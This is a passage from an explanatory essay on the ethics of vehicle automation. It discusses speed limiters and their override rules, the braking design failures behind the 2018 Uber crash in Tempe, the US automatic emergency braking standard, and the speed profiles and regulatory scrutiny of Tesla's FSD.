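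All these figures are predictions based on changes in speed, because a trial with 79 drivers is far too small to measure a change in deaths. The European Transport Safety Council expects the EU rules to cut road deaths by 20%, according to BGR's *Multiple US States Are Considering Mandating Speed-Limiting Devices*. The actual reduction depends partly on how often drivers switch off or override the system. The European Commission required carmakers to report both, and national authorities to pass on the totals at least every six months for two years from July 2024.

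### Limiters for convicted speeders

American lawmakers have mostly chosen stronger limiters for far fewer people. The dates below for Washington, D.C., come from BGR, and the rest come from *Speed limiters are moving beyond trucks. What happens next?* in the trucking magazine Land Line.

| Place | Start | Who may have to fit a device |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, D.C. | October 2025 | Drivers convicted of aggravated reckless driving |
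| Virginia | July 2026 | Drivers convicted of severe speeding, reckless driving or street racing |
| Maryland | October 2026 | Drivers convicted of repeat speeding, reckless driving or other serious offences |
| New York City (pilot) | 2027 | Drivers with 16 or more speed-camera tickets in a year |
| Arizona | July 2027 | Some serious speeders, as an alternative to losing their licence |
| Hawaii | January 2028 | Drivers convicted of excessive speeding or racing |
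| Illinois | January 2028 | Drivers who lose their licence after two serious speeding offences within 12 months |
| Georgia | July 2028 | Some drivers convicted of extreme speeding or reckless driving |
| Washington State | January 2029 | Drivers convicted of reckless or excessive speeding |

Maryland's date is less certain than the others because, in May, Land Line's *Super speeders could soon lose control to new safety tech* (2026) gave it as 2027. Hawaii's device for ordinary excessive speeding will be a passive aid, and only racing offences could lead to a limiter.

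In Virginia, a judge may order a speed limiter for someone convicted of reckless driving instead of suspending their licence, and must order one if the driver was going over 100 mph. WTVR's *Virginia law allows judges to install speed-limiting tech in cars of drivers* reports that these orders last from 60 days to six months and cover every car the driver owns or has registered. Tampering with the device is a crime. Three months into the programme, courts had referred 145 drivers and 90 devices were in use, according to WTKR's *Virginia reckless driving program installs 90 devices in first 3 months*. State police alone issued 31,622 speeding summonses in 2025, so the programme reaches a tiny share of the people who speed.

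Those few can do serious harm. WTOP's *New Virginia law lets judges put the brakes on extreme speeders* (2026) quotes Patrick Kepp, a Maryland police lieutenant who lost his legs in 2023 when a 19-year-old, already known to the police, hit him at 162 mph. Michael Cassidy, a retired Virginia judge who campaigns for the devices, asked what happens on the day a licence suspension ends, and the same question applies to a limiter. Most of the British drivers went back to their old speeds within a month, which suggests that a six-month order may protect other people for little longer than six months. But those drivers were ordinary volunteers, and convicted drivers may behave differently.

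### Whose good is it for?

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choice for that person's own good. Seat belt laws can be called paternalistic because a belt mainly protects the person wearing it. A speed limiter also protects everyone near the car. *Need for speed?*, an article in applied ethics, uses this difference to argue that the law should require nearly all vehicles to have a limiter that makes speeding impossible. It starts from the premise that the state can reduce the harm drivers do to others when they break the law by regulating how manufacturers design cars.

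On a street where children play, the danger to others is a good answer to the charge that speed limiters are paternalistic. It is a weaker answer on an empty road at three in the morning, where a speeding driver mostly endangers herself. Even there she has no legal right to speed, so a limiter takes away only her ability to break the law. But preventing an offence differs from punishing it. A court may excuse a driver who sped because her passenger was bleeding to death, whereas a limiter she cannot override would have stopped her from speeding at all.

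Court-ordered limiters are easier to defend because the driver has already endangered other people and may otherwise be unable to drive at all. Quang Nguyen, who sponsored Arizona's law, said in Land Line's *States turn to tech to slow down speed addicts* (2026) that the state had already removed the privilege of driving and the device would let people get to work. An Arizona driver can refuse the device and lose the licence instead. Todd Spencer, president of a truckers' association, objected that better training would do more for safety than gadgets. Training might help drivers who misjudge a safe speed, but it seems less likely to stop someone who already knows that 162 mph is dangerous.

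### When the driver may know better

Overtaking is the clearest everyday case where a driver might have a safety reason to exceed the limit. Suppose she is passing a lorry doing 50 mph on a two-lane road with a 60 mph limit, and has to gain 60 metres on it. At a steady 60 mph this takes 13 seconds and 360 metres of road. At 70 mph it takes 7 seconds and 210 metres. If an oncoming car appears when she is nearly past, briefly exceeding the limit may be her safest option.

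The British drivers said they felt at greater risk with the limiter when overtaking or driving in fast traffic, though they felt safer in most other conditions. These reports don't measure crash rates, and a driver who knows her car will not exceed 60 mph has good reason not to start a tight overtaking manoeuvre. Still, Carsten and Tate's model has no term for crashes that a limiter might cause, so its estimate of the mandatory version's benefits may be somewhat too high.

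Faulty data are a bigger problem. *States Are Forcing Speed-Limiter Devices on 'Super Speeders'* (Hurd, 2026) reports that some Virginia drivers have had trouble with satellite positioning that places the car on the wrong road. For example, a limiter might apply a street's 35 mph limit to a car on the 65 mph highway beside it. Virginia's devices cannot brake, but they can stop the driver from accelerating while traffic behind her approaches at 30 mph above her speed. With an advisory system, the same mistake would cause only a needless warning.

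Carsten and Tate reported no navigation failures in three months of road trials with an earlier test car. But that was one carefully prepared car on a test route, and thousands of cars across a country's whole road network will encounter more outdated maps and missing signs. A limit set too high is less noticeable than one set too low. If the system has the limit on a 30 mph street as 50, it gives no warning at 45, and a driver who has come to rely on it may not check.

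### The override is an ethical decision

Whoever writes the override rule decides how much freedom drivers keep to endanger others. Carsten and Tate's estimates give a rough idea of how many more fatal crashes an override would allow. Out of every 100 fatal crashes that would happen without ISA, 63 would remain with a mandatory limiter and 81 with a voluntary one that drivers can override, a difference of 18. The equipment costs the same in both cases, so the override saves no money.

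Carsten and Tate also described a compromise, a mandatory limiter that lets the driver exceed the limit a fixed number of times, for example to overtake. Some American states have chosen versions of it.

| Rule | What the driver may do |
|---|---|
| European Union, automatic slowing | Exceed the limit by any amount, as often as she likes |
| Arizona | Go up to 10 mph over the limit for 60 seconds |
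| Virginia | Go up to 5 mph over the limit for 30 seconds, twice each time she uses the car |
| Washington State | Override the limiter three times a month |

Virginia's rule suits overtaking because it would let the driver pass the lorry at 65 mph, which takes 9 seconds and 260 metres, but would not let anyone drive at 162 mph. It does not help when the map is wrong. On the highway that the device mistakes for a 35 mph street, she could reach only 40 mph. Under Washington's monthly allowance, a driver who has used all three overrides on ordinary trips has none left for an emergency.

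A stricter rule may also fail if the public rejects it. *Adoption and application of Intelligent Speed Assistance in UK Vehicles* (Essential Evidence 4 Scotland, 2024) summarises a British study in which transport stakeholders saw an override as important for public acceptance. Half of those who favoured systems that intervene thought advisory ones could come first to build trust. In *Science behind ISA* (2016), Carsten urged the EU to require a version that drivers can override, although his own estimates had favoured one that they cannot. Opposition may soften with use, since 56% of the drivers in the British trials approved of making everyone use ISA. But they had volunteered to drive with a limiter, so they were probably more open to it than most people.

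The European Commission also requires the owner's manual to tell drivers that they remain responsible for obeying the actual limit, whatever the car displays. This rule is fair only if drivers can override the limiter when it is wrong. If a lorry hits a Virginia driver from behind because her car would not go above 40 mph on a 65 mph highway, it would be hard to blame her for going too slowly. More of the responsibility would lie with the people who supplied the map, built the device and decided how far she could override it.

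## When to brake: emergency braking and the 2018 Uber crash

A speed limiter compares the car's speed with a limit somebody else has set, but automatic emergency braking (AEB) must estimate from its sensors whether the car is about to hit something. Braking hard when nothing is there jolts the people inside, and the car behind may run into them, but a person in the car's path may die if it fails to brake. With the same sensors and software, engineers can reduce missed braking only by accepting more false braking.

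### How certain the car should be

Suppose the sensors pick up a shape at the kerb, and the software puts the probability that it is a real hazard at *p*. Call the loss from false braking L_false and the loss from missed braking L_miss. If the car brakes, its expected loss is (1 − *p*) × L_false, because it loses only when the hazard isn't real. If it carries on, its expected loss is *p* × L_miss. Braking is better when *p* × L_miss is larger than (1 − *p*) × L_false, which means when

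*p* > L_false / (L_false + L_miss).

If a miss is 1,000 times worse than a false alarm, the car should brake whenever the probability of a real hazard exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. It should therefore brake for the shape at the kerb even if the shape is 99.8% likely to be a shadow.

In practice designers require much more certainty, partly because drivers will tolerate only so much false braking. Suppose a driver meets one hazard in ten years that only AEB would catch, and the car is only 0.1% certain of it when it has to brake. To catch that hazard, the car must also brake for about 1,000 similar but harmless shapes, or roughly two a week. Many drivers would switch such a system off if they could, and would then have no protection from it when they met the real hazard.

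False braking can also do much more harm than a jolt. According to Land Line, the US road-safety regulator has been investigating certain Freightliner trucks since 2023, after 18 complaints that they braked with no obstacle in the road. Some stopped completely in a traffic lane. Other truckers said that guardrails on a bend or the shadow of an overpass had triggered the brakes. A truck that stops suddenly on a motorway may kill someone, so a ratio of 1,000 is probably too high in that case.

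The formula also leaves out the option of waiting. A pedestrian who seems about to step out often stops at the kerb, and another fifth of a second of data may show whether she is stopping. But at 40 mph, waiting that long leaves the car 3.6 metres less in which to brake.

Finally, most cars with AEB have a driver who may brake anyway. If the driver would react in time to 95% of real hazards, the system's failure to brake matters in only the other 5%. A miss is then, on average, 50 times worse than false braking instead of 1,000 times, and the threshold rises to about 2%. This is a sound reason for a higher threshold as long as the driver is watching the road.

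### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had added its own automated driving system to the car, a Volvo XC90. The system had been driving for 19 minutes, with an employee, Rafaela Vasquez, in the driver's seat to supervise it. The road was dry and had street lighting, and the speed limit was 45 mph.

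The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's data. The times and speeds below come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the software took her for | What it predicted or did |
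|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Radar detected her, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Predicted that she would stay still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Predicted that she would stay still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Predicted that she would travel along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Switched between the same two predictions |
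| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Predicted that she would stay still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Predicted that she would travel along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Found her partly in the car's lane and planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Found her fully in the car's path, too late to steer round, and held off braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and began a plan to slow gradually |
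| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Vasquez turned the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later. The car had slowed slightly before the impact, mostly for a right turn at the next junction rather than in response to Herzberg.

The sensors detected her early enough, when the car was about 350 feet away. But each time the software changed its classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it could not detect that she was moving across the road. When a classification lasted long enough for a new history of positions to build up, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would stay in that lane. It also did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had trained its operators to expect such crossings, and they told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks, both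 there and elsewhere.

A lower threshold for emergency braking would probably not have helped until the last second and a half, because until then the software kept predicting that Herzberg would stay out of the car's way. But the software also kept changing its classification of her, which was a sign that those predictions were unreliable. Uber could have made the car ease off whenever this happened. Slowing gently from 45 to 35 mph delays the car by a few seconds and hardly endangers anyone behind, so by the same formula it requires far less certainty than an emergency stop.

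### The one-second delay

Uber's software had a special procedure for emergencies. An emergency was any situation where avoiding a collision would require braking very hard (decelerating at more than 7 metres per second squared) or very abruptly (increasing the deceleration faster than 5 metres per second cubed).

In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told the NTSB that it had added this "action suppression" because false alarms might otherwise cause extreme manoeuvres. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if braking within Uber's limits could still completely prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, as it did 0.2 seconds before it hit Herzberg.

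The delay was a crude way of raising the threshold, since a hazard that is still there after a second is more likely to be real. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay may be technically reasonable in an experimental system. Uber's decision not to brake hard when the car could no longer avoid a crash is much harder to defend. L_miss in the formula should include any harm that braking would prevent, but Uber's rule did not account for a pedestrian being much more likely to survive a collision at 20 mph than at 39.

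Besides the delay, Uber also limited how abruptly the car could brake. When the delay began, the car was a little over 20 metres from Herzberg. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the car had started braking then, within Uber's limits, it would still have hit her at just over 30 mph. Uber later raised the limit on abruptness to 20 metres per second cubed, which would have reduced the impact speed to the low 20s, with about a third of the energy. The calculation ignores the extra moment she would have had to walk clear.

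After the crash, Uber removed the delay and let the car brake hard even when braking could only reduce the impact. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, where the car needs less distance to stop and can wait longer before braking. Uber also changed the software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. The simulation is weak evidence of how the software would handle other unusual situations, since Uber's engineers already knew what had gone wrong in this one.

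### Why Volvo's own brakes were off

The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking system, City Safety, could recognise pedestrians and cyclists. It switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, to avoid conflicts between the two systems rather than false braking. Volvo and Uber said that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and would probably misread each other's signals. The car's brake module also had no way to choose between conflicting commands.

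Uber and Volvo solved both problems. Uber moved its radars to a different frequency, and the two companies agreed which system should have priority in which circumstances. When Uber resumed testing on public roads nine months after the crash, both systems were running.

Volvo simulated what City Safety would have done in 20 versions of the crash, with Herzberg walking at slightly different speeds and angles. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. The warning comes first because a false warning does less harm than false braking, so the system can issue it with less certainty. In 17 of the 20 versions the car missed her, because slowing down gave her time to walk out of its path. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

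The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in a good result. The car was also going slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which City Safety could respond to pedestrians. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, got similar results on a closed course with a standard 2017 XC90 and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Herzberg would probably have survived if Uber had left City Safety on.

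### The operator

In an emergency, Uber relied mainly on the operator. Vasquez had to watch the road and the system, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over if necessary. Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two people, one ready to take over and the other making notes on a laptop. Uber then gave the operator a tablet to simplify the note-taking and removed the second person, which let it put more test cars on the road. The lone operator had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet, and nobody else was in the car to notice if she stopped watching.

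Vasquez's phone was streaming a television programme throughout the drive. She looked down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone, for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. On her first lap of the route, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

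Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the tablet, but its records contradict this. According to Fox News, her lawyers later argued in court that she had been looking at an Uber messaging app for employees while the programme played.

Vasquez was clearly at fault, but her inattention was also predictable. The NTSB cited research from air traffic control, aviation and industrial monitoring which found that people are poor at watching for rare failures and get worse as failures become rarer. She had already completed this route 73 times with the system driving. Uber also knew that some of its operators used their phones. In less than a year, it had caught 18 of them on in-car video and dismissed nine. Yet it reviewed the recordings infrequently, usually after someone reported a problem, and the NTSB found no sign that it had ever checked hers.

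This also undermines the case for the one-second delay. If the operator reacts in time to 95% of hazards, raising the threshold from 0.1% to about 2% is justified. But an operator who looks away 34% of the time will catch at most about 66% of hazards, so the threshold should be no higher than about 0.3%. Uber designed the software for an attentive operator but did little to make sure that the operator paid attention.

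### Who answered for the death

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It said that Uber had contributed by assessing risks poorly, overseeing its operators weakly and failing to deal with their complacency. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, possibly because methamphetamine had impaired her judgement. These findings do not determine legal liability, and US law bars using NTSB reports as evidence in civil claims for damages.

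Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The court could reclassify the offence from a felony to a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's permission to test in the state eight days after the crash, and the company closed its Tempe operation that May. Sheila Polk, the attorney for neighbouring Yavapai County, reviewed the case and in March 2019 found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. So the operator was the only person convicted of a crime, and no jury considered whether the one-second delay was negligent.

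*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, describes the car as Level 3 and asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation. A person at Level 3 doesn't have to watch the road, but Uber required Vasquez to watch it throughout, like a driver at Level 2. She didn't, so her conviction seems fair. The article's question would matter more if she had been watching and had still reacted too late.

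### The US braking standard

In May 2024 the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, which requires automatic emergency braking on all new cars and light trucks. *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports that all 20 carmakers in a voluntary scheme already fit it to nearly all their vehicles up to 10,000 pounds. The standard would therefore mainly make the braking work better.

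According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, the standard requires a car to avoid touching a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph, to brake at up to 90 mph when a collision with a vehicle is imminent and at up to 45 mph for a pedestrian, and to detect pedestrians in daylight and in the dark. The Uber car was travelling at 43 to 45 mph at night, close to the 45 mph limit for pedestrian braking.

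Only two tests check for false braking. The car drives at 50 mph over a steel plate of the kind used to cover road trenches in one, and between two parked cars in the other. In both, the system must not slow the car by 0.25 g or more, about a quarter of the deceleration in a full emergency stop. Neither test includes the overpass shadows or guardrails that truckers complained about. A carmaker could therefore pass by lowering its threshold for braking, even if its cars braked more often for no reason in ordinary traffic.

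Honda, Nissan, Stellantis, Volkswagen, the parts maker Bosch and several trade bodies argued that the high test speeds in the new emergency braking rule may not be feasible and will cause mistaken braking, according to Automotive News' *New AEB rule will cause more phantom braking automakers say* (2024).

Physics partly supports their argument. At a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, a car approaching a stationary vehicle at 25 mph has to start braking 0.8 seconds before it would hit. At 50 mph it has to start 1.6 seconds before, and at 62 mph 2 seconds before. At the two higher speeds, a driver can wait longer than that and still steer round the vehicle, because moving two metres sideways at 5 metres per second squared takes about 0.9 seconds at any speed. At 62 mph the system may therefore have to brake about a second before an attentive driver would need to swerve, and it can't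 predict whether she will.

Better sensors would reduce both false and missed braking, but they cost more. John Bozzella, president of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, also complained that the standard would make vehicles more expensive. So the dispute is partly about how much carmakers and their customers should pay to avoid both errors.

The standard bans an off switch except in limited cases for law enforcement, as BodyShop Business' *NHTSA Issues Finalized Rule on Automatic Emergency Braking* explains. This removes one reason for a high braking threshold, since annoyed drivers won't be able to turn the system off. But a driver whose car keeps braking for shadows will have to put up with it, whereas a European driver can switch off speed assistance on every trip.

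NHTSA made small changes in November 2024, including clearer rules for warning signals and a correction to one pedestrian test, but rejected the industry's other requests. The Alliance challenged the standard in a federal appeals court in January 2025. The court put the case on hold the following month so that the new administration could review the standard.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline from September 2029 to September 2031 for major carmakers, and from 2030 to 2032 for small manufacturers. The 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA issues a final rule, although its press release, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the extension sound settled. The agency said that in preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. It is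 also worried that carmakers could not certify some vehicles in time and so could not sell them.

Safety advocates called the delay unnecessary, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). NHTSA had estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives a year, so a two-year delay could eventually lead to about 720 more deaths. The number would be lower if carmakers improved their systems anyway, or if many could not have met the 2029 deadline. The estimate also doesn't show how much false braking would be acceptable in return. NHTSA has asked carmakers and the public for data on how often false braking happens and how dangerous it is.

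## Tesla's speed profiles: when the user picks the risk

Uber's engineers decided how long their test car would wait before braking, but Tesla leaves part of a similar decision to its customers. Drivers using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, pick a speed profile, which changes how fast the car goes and how often it changes lanes. FSD can steer, turn at junctions and follow a route through a city, but Tesla classes it as Level 2, so the driver must watch the road throughout.

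### From Sloth to Mad Max

Tesla added driving styles to FSD in October 2021. According to Not Tesla App's *Tesla introducing Autopilot driving styles with FSD Profiles*, the three styles, Chill, Average and Assertive, differed in following distance and acceleration, among other things. Version 14, which Tesla began releasing in October 2025, increased the number to five, including Sloth, which was new, and Mad Max. Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode* notes that Tesla had already used the name Mad Max for a mode in 2018, before FSD was available.

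The descriptions below combine Tesla's Model 3 owner's manual, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, with the release notes that the tracking service Tessie reproduces in *Version 2025.32.8.20* (2025).

| Profile | Speed | Lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Sloth | At or below the speed limit | More conservative choice of lane than Chill |
| Chill | Higher than Sloth | Slower lanes, very few lane changes |
| Standard | "Normal", adjusted to the flow of traffic | No description |
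| Hurry | Faster | More frequent lane changes |
| Mad Max | Faster than Hurry | More frequent lane changes than Hurry |

Only Sloth's description mentions the speed limit, and none of the descriptions includes a number. A reviewer at Teslarati, a Tesla news site, found that Hurry seemed to top out at 10 mph over the limit, but that is one driver's impression of one software version.

Besides the profile, FSD uses posted limits, navigation data, the speed of other vehicles and historical data from other Teslas to set the car's speed. If Tesla drivers have habitually sped on a road, that may therefore influence how fast later Teslas drive there, though Tesla does not explain how much this history counts.

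Sloth is the default profile. Tesla North's *Tesla Is Making FSD Drive Slower on Purpose for New Owners* (2026) suggests that this helps newcomers, who can be alarmed when the car exceeds the limit soon after they switch FSD on. But the car starts each trip in the last profile the driver chose. A driver who selects Mad Max once because she is late for a flight will still be in Mad Max the next morning unless she changes it.

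### No exact maximum

Before version 14, a driver could also set a maximum speed as a percentage above the detected limit. The scroll wheel on the steering wheel now moves between profiles instead of adjusting that maximum. EVANNEX, which sells Tesla accessories, reported in *Tesla Just Confirmed Max Speed Control Is Not Coming Back to FSD* that Tesla does not plan to restore the old setting. Tesla wants the software to learn each driver's preferences from when she intervenes.

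Whether a driver can set an exact cap therefore depends on the car and the country. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* manual for the 2012 to 2020 Model S still lists the percentage setting, and European versions have one too. An American driver with a newer car and version 14 has only the profiles. If Standard is too fast for her and Chill is too slow, she can brake, but braking switches FSD off.

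A driver who selects Hurry chooses a tendency and lets the software pick the speed, whereas with ordinary cruise control she would set an exact speed, such as 110 km/h instead of 100. The software does more of the driving, and she has less precise control over the danger she creates for other people. Learning from her interventions might bring the speed closer to what she wants, but it would make the choice even harder to examine. After a crash, an investigator could ask her why she set cruise control to 110 more easily than why the software had learned, from months of her small corrections, to drive slightly faster past schools.

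Profiles also bundle speed with lane changes. A driver might want to keep up with motorway traffic but stay in her lane to avoid troubling the drivers behind. The Hurry profile gives her the speed only if she also accepts extra lane changes.

### The rolling-stop recall

The first clear regulatory test of a programmed traffic violation in FSD concerned stop signs. Tesla's software let cars roll through some junctions where every approach has a stop sign. Drivers who chose the Assertive profile saw a notice that the car might do this.

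According to Tesla's 2022 recall report to NHTSA, the car could go through a junction without stopping only if several conditions were met. It had to be travelling below 5.6 mph, with sufficient visibility and no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists detected nearby. Every road entering the junction also had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars and removed the feature with a software update. It knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the feature. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said there had been no safety issue, because the cars slowed to about 2 mph and continued only if the way was clear.

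Musk's argument has some merit, because many human drivers roll through empty junctions at walking pace, and the added danger would be tiny if the sensors were perfect. But the conditions for rolling through depended on what the car had detected, and a full stop also protects a cyclist the car has missed. The rule saved the occupant a second or two by making that cyclist slightly less safe.

In practice, a driver's legal duty to supervise has not excused the manufacturer. FSD was already a Level 2 system at the time of the recall, yet NHTSA treated the programmed behaviour as a safety problem for Tesla to fix. In February 2023 Tesla recalled 362,758 cars over a wider set of problems, including incomplete stops and poor responses to changes in the speed limit.

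### Red lights and wrong lanes

On 7 October 2025, just as Tesla was releasing version 14, NHTSA opened a broader investigation into traffic violations by FSD. NHTSA's *Investigation PE25012* (2025) covers an estimated 2,882,566 cars. The agency started with 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, with no reported deaths.

These reports vary considerably as evidence. Forty-four are complaints from vehicle owners, and the other 14 are media reports or crash reports that manufacturers must file under a federal order. In six of the crash reports, a Tesla with FSD engaged ran a red light at a junction and then hit another vehicle. Four of those crashes injured someone. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested to NHTSA that the fault might be repeatable. Tesla has since acted to correct the problem there. Other reports describe cars crossing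 into oncoming lanes, turning towards wrong-way signs or going straight on from a lane marked for turning.

This investigation was a preliminary evaluation, which NHTSA uses to find out whether there is a defect. NHTSA said that FSD had "induced vehicle behavior that violated traffic safety laws", which goes further than repeating a complaint. But it had not determined whether the violations amounted to a defect or how often they happened.

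By 3 December the number of complaints had risen to 62, according to NHTSA's letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). NHTSA also had 14 crash reports and four media reports. The rise in complaints may reflect more violations, or just more owners hearing about the investigation.

Neither document is mainly about speeding. The letter defines the alleged defect as violations involving red lights, wrong-way driving, improper lanes and railway crossings. It requests dozens of details about each incident, such as the software version and the car's speed when an alert first sounded, but not the speed profile. So even complete answers might not show whether cars in Hurry commit more violations than cars in Chill.

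The letter is more useful for judging who could have prevented a crash. For every crash, NHTSA asks Tesla to assess whether an attentive driver could have intervened in time, and to supply a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation. NHTSA had said when it opened the investigation that it would examine whether FSD's unexpected actions "forestall the driver's supervision". If a car stops completely at a red light and then sets off while the light is still red, a driver who had reasonably relaxed may have only a second or so to notice and brake.

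### Mad Max and the responsible human

Later in October 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla for information about Mad Max mode. Shepardson reported for Reuters that some drivers on social media said cars in this mode could exceed the speed limit. Engadget also mentioned reports of cars rolling through stop signs. These were owners' accounts and videos, and NHTSA's request did not confirm them.

NHTSA added that the human behind the wheel is "fully responsible" for driving the car and obeying traffic law. Tesla did not immediately reply to Reuters but reposted a message that praised the mode for weaving through traffic "at an incredible pace" and recommended it to anyone running late. In its release notes, Tesla warns that the speed FSD selects may differ from the limit and that the driver is responsible for the speed at all times.

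It is fairer to hold a driver responsible for speeding than for most other violations. Speeding is usually gradual, the display shows the speed, and an attentive driver has time to brake or choose a slower profile. She has much less chance to intervene when the car suddenly moves into an oncoming lane. A driver using the Mad Max profile also selected it herself, and its name suggests aggressive driving.

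Tesla can still be responsible even though the driver is fully responsible. It decided to offer the mode, chose how far over the limit it would go and kept that number out of the manual. A getaway driver is fully responsible for a robbery, and so is the person who planned it. The rolling-stop recall was based on the same reasoning. However, ordinary cruise control has always let drivers exceed the limit, and regulators have accepted it, whereas few cars had ever had a feature for running stop signs. That may explain why regulators are more lenient about speeding, but it does not show that speeding is less dangerous.

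Tesla's published safety figures do not show how dangerous each speed profile is. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of evidence for European regulators, reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions with FSD than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the type of road. The comparison separates results by road, type of control and date, but not by speed profile, so a low average for FSD as a whole could hide a higher rate in Mad Max.

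The same dashboard includes results from repeated test drives in six European cities between June and November 2025. Trained drivers sat at the wheel, and a test counted as a failure if the driver had to step in. FSD passed 99.2% of tests at junctions but 92.9% of those at stop signs, where drivers intervened 191 times in 2,707 tests. Tesla recorded no safety-critical events. These are the company's own results, and they cover European test software rather than Mad Max on American roads.

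Tests by others produced less favorable results on speed. Dagens PS, a Swedish business site, reports in *Teslas robottaxi under lupp* that tests in Belgium and Denmark found the cars could have trouble reading and following speed limits and road signs. One car in Copenhagen drove onto a cycle path. The article gives no rates, so it is unclear how often these errors happen.

Tesla does not offer Mad Max, the most aggressive profile, everywhere. When version 14 reached Australia in June 2026, The Driven, an electric-car news site, found only four profiles, from Sloth to Hurry.

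### Europe sets a ceiling

American carmakers certify their own vehicles and the regulator checks them afterwards, whereas in the European Union a manufacturer needs approval first. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, tested FSD for more than a year and a half and approved it for use in the Netherlands in April 2026. RDW stresses that the driver remains responsible and that the European and American versions are not comparable, so evidence about one is weak evidence about the other.

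The Dutch approval originally let drivers set FSD to exceed the detected limit by up to 50%. UA.News' *Tesla limits driver-assistance speeding in Europe* gives the example of a car doing 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone. This was odd for the EU, where every new car must have speed assistance to discourage its driver from exceeding the limit.

Finland's transport agency, Traficom, examined the setting while deciding whether to accept the Dutch approval. Traficom (2026) explained that FSD would keep adapting to the situation rather than simply drive at the maximum the driver had set, as cruise control does. The car also could not exceed 120 km/h on a motorway. Tesla argued that without the setting, a car that misread a speed limit as lower than it was might travel dangerously slowly, and one that obeyed the limit exactly might disrupt traffic when everyone else was speeding.

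Traficom viewed FSD positively overall and did not dispute its potential safety benefits. But it noted that the same setting allowed deliberate speeding, which is very common in Finland, and that a system based on deep learning may handle situations outside its training poorly.

The argument about misread limits has some merit. If the car misreads a 50 km/h limit as 30, a 10% margin lets it reach only 33, while a 50% margin lets it reach 45. A Virginia driver whose court-ordered limiter makes the same mistake is stuck at the wrong speed, but a Tesla driver can take over and drive at 50 herself. A tight cap on FSD is therefore somewhat inconvenient for her but doesn't trap her in front of faster traffic.

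Tesla supports the argument about traffic flow with a study of 708 samples from its European test fleet in which FSD was exceeding the detected speed limit. It removed the samples at very low speeds and compared the other 680 with nearby traffic going the same way. The Tesla was no faster than the median vehicle in 98% of these samples, and it was never faster than the fastest vehicle.

This is reasonable evidence that FSD was keeping up with traffic rather than outpacing it. But Tesla included only moments with at least one other vehicle nearby, which leaves out the driver alone on a residential street at night. The drivers were also test staff, who may be less inclined than customers to choose a high setting. And matching the traffic is a good defence only if the traffic is going at an acceptable speed, because a speeding car is just as dangerous to a child at the kerb when the car in front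 is speeding too.

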